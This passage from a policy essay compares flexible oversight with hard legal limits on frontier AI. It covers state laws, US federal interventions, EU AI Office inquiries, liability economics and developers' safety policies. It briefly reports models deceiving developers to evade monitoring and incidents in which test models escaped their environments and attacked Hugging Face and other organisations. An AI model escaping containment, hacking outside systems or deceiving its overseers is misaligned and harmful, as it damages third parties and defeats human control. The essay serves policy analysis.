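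The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. An incident can qualify without any injury if a catastrophe destroys more than $1 billion of property. It can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model gave a novice working instructions for a weapon and the novice never used them, the developer would apparently have nothing to report. The state would therefore hear about many failures only after they had done serious harm.

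A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California, and up to the same amount for a first violation in New York. But neither law sets a minimum for what the framework must achieve. A company could comply with a very high danger threshold, as long as it explained the threshold clearly and followed it. The laws also give companies a reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break than a loose one. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

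A company can also change its framework without needing anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a weaker commitment may already be in use when the public learns of it. In early 2026, Anthropic altered its commitment to pause development, and California's law could at most require it to explain the change.

New York's final act contains one outright ban on deployment. No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

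One objection to this kind of oversight is that companies can bend it to their interests, which political scientists call capture. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. Her official reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the word "unreasonable" in the bill's bar on risky releases, but New York removed the bar when it could have made it more precise. The industry was lobbying legislators over a binding prohibition, so the episode does not show that discretion is easier to capture than rules are. But this retreat happened in public, and a regulator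 who goes easy on a company in a private meeting leaves much less evidence.

A second weakness is that the state knows mainly what the company tells it. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate. California's law partly remedies this by protecting employees who assess catastrophic risks if they go to the attorney general with reasonable grounds to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger. But employees can only disclose what somebody in the company has noticed. A hard limit can fail for the same reason, so this weakness is an argument for independent inspection under either system.

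Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the law will produce useful evidence. A law like this can inform a backstop, but it gives nobody the power to take a dangerous model off the market, so it cannot serve as the backstop itself.

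### Washington's unpublished criteria

The federal government had that power in 2026 and used it without saying when it would do so again. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to let the government review frontier models before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary, reports that the review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order said it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". J. Benton Heath, writing for Just Security on 8 June, argued that it could not have created one anyway, because the administration needed a statute to do so and the order named none.

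Four days later the Commerce Department used one, the export-control law, to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so everyone lost access. It also summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

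On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as evidence that the treatment of Anthropic was becoming policy for the whole industry.

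Whether it amounts to licensing depends on how free OpenAI was to refuse. Formally, it received a request, and no official ordered it to wait. But the government had just forced a competitor to switch off its best models, so OpenAI would have been reckless to treat the request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calls the scheme a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and an article from the liberal Center for American Progress agrees. Both inferred the rules from how the government behaved. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) appeared in the legal publication Lawfare. It remained unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether companies could still share models with other governments. Conner also wrote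 the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent assessments.

The secrecy makes the standard even more uncertain than standards ordinarily are. Montana's drivers could at least read the words "reasonable and prudent", but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions that shape the industry without spelling out any rules. A standard usually becomes clearer as decisions accumulate, but only if people can read them. After two interventions in one month, other developers still could not tell which features of a model had caused concern or what would have satisfied the officials.

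The government has some reason to keep the technical details of such a framework secret. A list of exactly which hacking abilities worry it could help hackers, and officials may be relying on classified intelligence. But these concerns do not justify withholding the kinds of harm that can trigger a restriction, the deadline for a decision or the means of appeal, all of which the European Union publishes for its own powers.

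Unpublished criteria also leave room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, and that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The Center offers no evidence that the June order was retaliation and accepts that it may have been legitimate, but outsiders cannot tell. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, approves of the structure the June order created but objects that it is not mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a statutory blocking power in November. These critics want discretion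 with a legal basis, published criteria and a way to appeal, and none of them sees the events of June as a reason to replace that discretion with a list of bans.

### How the seven assumptions have fared

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions, and accept that relying more on rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Events in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to all seven.

They assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast. The speed is hard to dispute, given how quickly Washington went from opposing AI regulation to approving individual releases. Understanding has improved in one respect, because two states have agreed on the same short list of catastrophes to prevent. But it is still uncertain whether a particular model could cause one, as Anthropic's hesitation over its September model shows.

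The assumption that safety practices are immature is now only partly true. Both legislatures found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, which is why the law could require them. The content of these frameworks is much less settled. Anthropic's policy, for example, has gone through nine versions in three years.

Developers are also supposed to be best placed to invent new safeguards. They still have the staff and unrestricted access to their own models, and nothing in these two years suggests that anyone has overtaken them. But a company that invents a safeguard is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is good enough.

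That leads to the assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The lobbying in New York supports this assumption, as does Anthropic's explanation that competition keeps it from adopting some safety measures on its own. Schuett and colleagues admit that such a difference could count for either approach, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule.

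They expect large developers to be able to cope with regulatory uncertainty, and so far those developers have. Anthropic went without two leading models for nineteen days and released their successors in September, while OpenAI waited twelve days for its broad launch. But RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". RANE itself warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, though this is still a forecast. The expectation also doesn't account for customers, who lost Fable 5 without warning, or smaller developers, who are less able to afford a delay.

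The last two assumptions are in tension. The first is that regulators lack expertise and information, and the evidence for it is strong. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the Trump administration had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. PYMNTS, which reports the remarks, also quotes him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The second is that regulators are still better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible for obvious failures, since an official can notice that a company skipped a test without knowing how to design one. It is less plausible when the company ran the test and the test missed something, because the official then has to know what a better test would have found.

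Almost nothing in these two years tests that second assumption. California and New York do not ask their officials to judge whether a framework is adequate, and British regulators have no power to examine a model before release. The US Commerce Department did judge one, but it published nothing that would let an outsider decide whether Anthropic's objections were right. If officials cannot make such judgements well, they end up deferring to the company they are supposed to supervise, and a crude rule that a non-expert can check looks more attractive. But officials who lack the knowledge to supervise closely would probably also set that rule in the wrong place. Either way, the government needs its own experts, and hiring them takes longer than drafting an order.

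## The argument from harm that cannot be undone

Flexible oversight relies on correcting mistakes, and the main argument for hard legal limits is that some AI disasters would be too large and too permanent to correct. It runs as follows:

1. Some harms from AI would be vast and irreversible.
2. Penalties after the event cannot adequately prevent such harms.
3. A prohibition that the authorities enforce before the event can prevent them.
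4. The law should therefore forbid, in advance, the acts that risk causing them.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that a ban's drawbacks are smaller than the harm it prevents and that no milder measure would prevent that harm equally well.

### What counts as irreversible

The word "irreversible" can mean several things. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes two stricter meanings. An act can be irreversible because it closes off options that people may want once they know more, or because it destroys something that has no substitute, such as a species, so that no payment makes up for the loss.

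AI could cause either kind of loss without the other. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the option of withdrawing the model, even if nobody ever misuses it. Switching off a model the day it helps someone start an engineered epidemic would not bring back the irreplaceable lives the epidemic destroys. A wrong diagnosis that kills one patient is also irreversible, but doctors accept that risk because treatment saves far more people than it kills. Irreversibility therefore justifies a ban only if the harm is also very large, or if the act has little benefit to set against it.

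Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a vast harm from AI is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on how to calculate one. The paper compares AI with nuclear power, where a landmark 1975 study estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. Engineers start from the accident they fear, such as damage to the reactor's core, and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts, human errors and outside events that could cause it. They then estimate the probability of each and combine the results. The method works if engineers can list the ways a system may fail. A frontier model has too many possible uses for such a list, and its errors can be hard to notice. Most research on AI catastrophes therefore consists of scenarios, with few ways to tell which are more likely.

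So the first premise rests on plausible scenarios. Waiting until the risk can be measured may mean waiting until after the disaster, but a legislature that acts now cannot know how much danger its law removes.

### Deciding without probabilities

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that precautions against the worst case make sense whenever catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate the expected cost of a catastrophic loss. Politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. Sometimes nobody knows the probability of the disaster.

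*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) is about that last situation and uses AI as one of its examples. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which you either receive $100 or get shot under option A, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist under option B. If you had no idea of the odds, you would be foolish to choose A for an extra $50.

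The illustration works because it meets three conditions that Gardiner takes from John Rawls. The chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, cares little about what they would give up by choosing the cautious option, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the risky one. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, since otherwise any wild fear would justify a ban.

Stopping AI development as a precaution would give up a great deal. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and some of those losses would be as permanent as the disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban delays by three years a set of medicines that would save 20,000 lives a year, which leads to 60,000 deaths. If the ban prevents a disaster that would kill 10 million people, it saves lives on balance only if the probability of that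 disaster was above 0.6%. A narrower ban that delays only a twentieth of the medical work causes 3,000 deaths, which lowers the threshold to 0.03%. Nobody can say with confidence whether the true probability is above either figure, but a legislator could support the narrower ban while believing the disaster to be much less likely.

Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the maximin rule, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look out of date. He also imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If this society spends whatever it takes to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left to spend on the hazards that are very likely to occur.

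Sunstein gives less weight to economists' standard objection that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. The objection assumes that people have probabilities and ignore them, whereas the rule is meant for people who have none. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often say that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%, and then weigh costs against benefits in roughly the usual way.

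His own advice depends on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and on how much officials would give up by ruling it out. They can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. Strong measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. This reasoning supports a law against giving novices working instructions for a biological weapon, because novices have almost no legitimate use for them. It gives weaker support to a law against building any model capable of producing such instructions, since the same knowledge helps vaccine researchers. If that law delayed defences against a natural epidemic, it could itself contribute to mass death, and maximin gives little guidance when both options have a terrible worst case.

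### Why the threat of damages may be too weak

The threat of damages already makes companies more careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether this threat is enough or the state should regulate safety directly.

| Consideration | General effect | Catastrophic harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability works better if companies do, regulation if the authorities do | Developers usually know more, which favours liability |
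| Whether the company could pay for all the harm | If not, the threat of damages is too weak | The harm could exceed any company's assets, which favours regulation |
| Whether the company would face a lawsuit | If it might escape one, the threat is again too weak | Proving a model's part in an attack would be hard, which favours regulation |
| Administrative costs | Courts act only after harm, while regulators work all the time | Favours liability, but the costs are small beside the possible harm |

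The limit on what a company can pay matters most here. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project would gain a firm $8 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on average the project leaves society $2 billion worse off. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would abandon it. But this firm can pay at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is only $5 billion, and it proceeds because it expects to make $3 billion. Damages would deter it only if it had more than $800 billion to lose, because 1% of $800 billion equals the gain.

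The threat is weaker still because liability would be hard to prove. If a novice used a model to make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would have to find the novice, recover the conversations and show that the model had provided help a textbook could not. If they had an even chance of success, the firm's expected liability would fall to $2.5 billion.

The law could require the firm to insure against the full harm. A fair premium would be $10 billion, which is more than the project earns, so the firm would abandon the project. The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because half the premium would cover harm that it could never have paid for anyway. However, insurers probably could not pay a $1 trillion claim either, and they would need to know the 1% chance of disaster to set the premium. Courts could instead award extra damages for smaller accidents. If the project also had a 10%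 chance of causing a minor accident, an additional $50 billion in damages for that accident would supply the missing $5 billion of expected liability. This would work only if the firm expected a minor accident from the same cause to come before the disaster.

The example also shows that the failure of liability does not by itself justify a ban. Suppose a precaution costing $6 billion would remove the danger entirely. It would save society $10 billion in expected harm but save the firm only $5 billion in expected liability, so the firm would not take it. If the law required the precaution, the project would go ahead safely and yield a net gain of $2 billion, whereas a ban would yield no gain. A ban is the better law only if no adequate precaution exists, or if the authorities cannot tell whether the firm has taken one.

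Shavell thinks that the law already follows this logic fairly well, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and directly constraining activities that create major health or environmental hazards. His other work is more cautious about regulators. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that regulation does not reduce risk by the right amount either, because regulators know too little about the risk, and that combining it with liability is generally best. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* adds that regulators have to check firms that never hurt anyone, whereas courts examine conduct only after an accident. This saves a meaningful amount for ordinary products, but if a regulator spent $5 million examining each of 60 frontier releases a year, the total cost would be $300 million, or 3% of the expected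 harm from the single project in the example.

### Prices and sanctions

A legislature could also charge the firm the full expected harm of $10 billion before it starts. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguishes such a price, which people pay for doing what the law permits, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing what it forbids. A company's costs rise smoothly with the harm it causes under a price, but jump under a sanction as soon as it crosses the legal line. According to Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary of Cooter's article, most people obey a reasonable law with a reasonable sanction, so drawing the line in the right place may matter more than getting the penalty exactly right. Prices have an advantage where the cost of complying varies widely between companies, because each can judge whether the activity is worth the charge.

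For Cooter, the choice between a price and a sanction depends on what officials know. A price has to match the harm, so it suits cases where officials can measure the harm but cannot tell which conduct is best. A sanction only has to be large enough to deter, so it suits cases where officials know what they want to prevent but cannot reliably estimate the damage.

This favours sanctions for AI catastrophes, though it does not remove the problem of unknown probabilities. To decide on a ban, officials need to know only whether the project's chance of disaster is above 0.8%, where the expected harm begins to exceed the gain. Estimates of 2% and 5% would lead to the same ban, but to charges of $20 billion and $50 billion. An estimate that was too low, such as 0.5%, would lead to the wrong decision under both systems. Officials would either set a charge of $5 billion, which the firm would pay,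 or allow the project. For a disaster that has never happened, they may be unable to tell even whether the chance is above 0.8%.

A sanction for the forbidden act can also work with a much smaller penalty than damages for the resulting harm. To deter a firm that simply compares costs and gains,

penalty × chance of having to pay it > gain.

The firm pays damages only if the disaster happens. If the chance of disaster is 1%, damages would have to exceed $800 billion to deter the firm, which does not have that much money. If the law instead punishes the act itself, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, a penalty of just over $16 billion is enough. This advantage depends entirely on the inspectors, because if they have only a 1% chance of catching the act, the ban deters the firm no better than the threat of damages.

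### What early enforcement needs

Like any backstop, a ban needs someone who can detect a breach in time to stop it. Its penalties must also reach the people who made the decision to break it. A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, and much of the loss falls on shareholders, while the executives responsible may already have collected their bonuses and left. A prison sentence does not depend on the company's assets, but it deters people only if they believe they will be caught.

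Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as precedents for treating some risks as intolerable. The two treaties differ greatly in how anyone would discover a breach.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, partly under the cover of a civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but had no right to send anyone to investigate. Russian president Boris Yeltsin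 acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and relevant factories and to admit inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague. The inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States eliminated the last declared stockpile in July 2023. They had much less success with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine after that. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its stocks. The following year somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former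 spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

Inspections are probably only part of the reason the chemical treaty achieved more. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by the 1990s, so the states that held them were more willing to give them up. It is also easier to count tonnes of nerve agent than to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. The biological treaty allows agents that have a peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory is violating the treaty can depend on what its scientists intend.

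AI has some of the same difficulty. A very large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide, so inspectors could use records of chips and electricity to check compliance with a limit on the size of training runs. To learn what a model can do or what its users want from it, they would need access to the model itself. However, a national law on AI would bind companies rather than states, which no court can imprison. Companies should be easier to control than the Soviet army was, because their staff, customers and bank accounts are mostly within reach of some government. The weapons treaties also rely on national law for this purpose, since they oblige members to outlaw the weapons at home, as the American biological weapons statute does.

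### The European Commission's first inquiries

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Those rules do not include a ban on dangerous models, but the Commission's powers are a useful test of whether an authority can step in early, as a hard limit would require.

The European Commission's powers form a sequence, starting with the power to demand documents and information from a provider by a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If these are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives a second ground for an evaluation, to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including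 its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Providers that refuse face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. Finally, the Commission can have a model restricted or recalled under Article 93. Before it orders a provider to reduce a risk, however, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", according to the AI Act Service Desk text.

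The first inquiries concern two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office reportedly found these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the recipients, but said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

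On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

This is slow for a system that is supposed to act before harm. The models had already broken into other organisations when the companies disclosed the incidents, and the Commission had not opened a formal investigation four months after gaining its powers. But the incidents happened around the time the powers took effect, the damage was limited, and nothing suggests that the Commission saw an emergency. It might move faster if a model were helping someone to build a weapon, but it would first have to know that this was happening.

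A more serious doubt is whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, while legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiries as raising the question of whether the law covers models that escape in testing. If it does not, the Commission could take a model off the market but would have no authority over the testing during which these models escaped. Intervening in the market is right for the many harms that begin with a release, but a model that escapes from its developer can do harm without ever being for sale.

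Fines would not make up for this. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the Act sets higher fines for prohibited uses. Even if the Commission was certain to catch it, a company with $60 billion in yearly sales would risk at most $1.8 billion, well below the $8 billion that the firm in the earlier example stood to gain. The company would also pay the fine, not the executives who made the decision. The Commission's main leverage is its power to close the European market to a model.

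### Constitutional limits in the United States

American law adds an obstacle if the act that a government wants to stop counts as speech. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders or licensing requirements that stop people from saying something before they have said it. Courts prefer to punish unlawful speech afterwards, whereas hard limits on AI are meant to prevent harm before it happens.

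In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how courts would treat two policies. Under approval regulation, developers would need the government's permission to train or release a model. Under research classification, officials could declare findings about AI secret, as they do with nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, so their doubts about these policies are stronger evidence than their optimism.

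They are most doubtful about research classification. It would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. That wording goes back to the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. "Irreparable" is close to what supporters of hard limits mean by irreversible, so American law already contains a version of their argument. But the legal test requires much better evidence, because officials must show that the danger is direct and immediate, while Sunstein's principle would have them act without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A paper that might, after years of further work, help someone build an uncontrollable system would be unlikely to meet the test.

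The government has won such a case at least once. In 1979 a federal judge, applying the Atomic Energy Act, stopped a magazine called The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war, which would end everyone's right to publish. The government dropped the case months later, after another publication printed similar information, and no higher court ever decided whether the order was lawful.

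Approval regulation has better prospects, partly because a model may not count as speech. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The government classed such software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it. A federal district court held that his code was speech and that the licence was a prior restraint. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people do not read. They infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers describe to one another but not a model's weights. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent, so their conclusion is a prediction. The distinction matters for hard limits because neither a research finding nor a model's weights can be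 taken back once published, but a legislature could probably forbid only the publication of weights.

Even if courts did treat models as speech, Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive as an administrative prior restraint, a category for licensing schemes with procedural safeguards. They see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance, so officials could not base an AI licensing system on older statutes. Agencies also write rules slowly, and a rule that takes two years might arrive after the models it was meant to cover. Mark and Scher worry least about due process. They still advise regulators to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to build or release a model, because a company can demand a hearing before the government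 takes away an entitlement.

These objections are stronger against broad official discretion than against a narrow ban. Mark and Scher think that whether either policy survives in court will depend on how specific it is. Congress could answer much of the objection about authority and some of the objection about speech by passing a statute that bans the release of a defined kind of model and gives a prompt hearing to any developer that disputes the decision. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic would have been easier to challenge than such a statute, but the government withdrew it before any court ruled.

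## Limits under pressure

Besides the danger of irreversible harm, supporters of hard legal limits point to the pressure on the people who decide. Anyone allowed to decide case by case can find a reason to cross a line when they would benefit from crossing it, or when a rival is about to cross it anyway. Those are the cases the line was meant for, so supporters conclude that the decision must not be left to these people.

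An example with invented figures shows how the pressure works. Two competing developers have each promised not to release a certain kind of model. Breaking the promise would cost either developer $3 billion because customers would trust it less. The table gives one developer's profit in billions of dollars.

| The developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
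| Hold back | 10 | 1 |
| Release, with no promise or law against it | 12 | 5 |
| Release, breaking a promise | 9 | 2 |
| Release, breaking a law with an expected penalty of $5 billion | 7 | 0 |

With no promise or law, each developer earns more by releasing whatever its rival does, so both release and earn 5, when they could have earned 10 by both holding back. A promise makes holding back the better choice only if the rival also holds back (10 for keeping the promise, 9 for breaking it). A developer that expects its rival to release does better to break its promise (2 against 1). A law makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, and gives each developer a reason to expect that the other will obey. But it works only if it applies to both developers, which a national law may not, and if the government doesn't give way when it comes under pressure itself.

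### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put the matching safety measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Its board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

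Anthropic foresaw the pressure from rivals and at first mostly rejected it as an excuse. When it measured how much danger a model added, it left other companies' language models out of the comparison, to avoid a race to the bottom. It would loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes the policy as unilateral and the pause commitment as perhaps its most notable part.

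A later revision widened the exception. By May 2025 a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had.

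The version of 24 February 2026 dropped the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. It promises no delay in the situation that seems most likely, where several firms are close together and at least one is careless. But it kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

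Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act. Second, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the US government had done little about safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The collective action problem among rival developers underlay all three reasons.

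Anthropic feared ending up in the right-hand column of the table. It acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so expecting pressure was enough to make it change its promise. This supports the argument for hard limits, as does Anthropic's conclusion that third parties would best implement its recommendations by governing all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation.

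However, the episode is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the footnote had already made the old commitments conditional, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think it was better to drop the commitment openly than to keep it and use the footnote. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could trigger a costly pause. A statute that relied on developers' own tests would give them the same incentive.

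The promises had some effect. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it activated in May 2025. In its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger until the company had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. Companies can therefore hold back even when this delays their own work, and a promise may help them do so, but OpenAI still judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to resume.

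### Clauses that depend on competitors

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their safeguards depend on other companies. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the fuller text, in which OpenAI adds that it would share information to support this last claim. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures only if other organisations adopted similar ones.

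OpenAI's clause was narrower than Anthropic's footnote, because OpenAI had to confirm that a rival had passed a threshold, while Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on track to pass one. But if the rival used almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still keep its promise to be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is a stronger restraint, although OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and a second dangerous model may add little risk once one is already available. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

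Each of these companies has a defensible reason for its clause. But if one developer abandons its safeguards, the clauses could release the others from theirs. A statute that binds every developer has no such clause unless legislators write one in.

### The Pentagon's demand

In early 2026 Anthropic came under pressure from a customer instead of a competitor, and this time it kept its limits. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of its model Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

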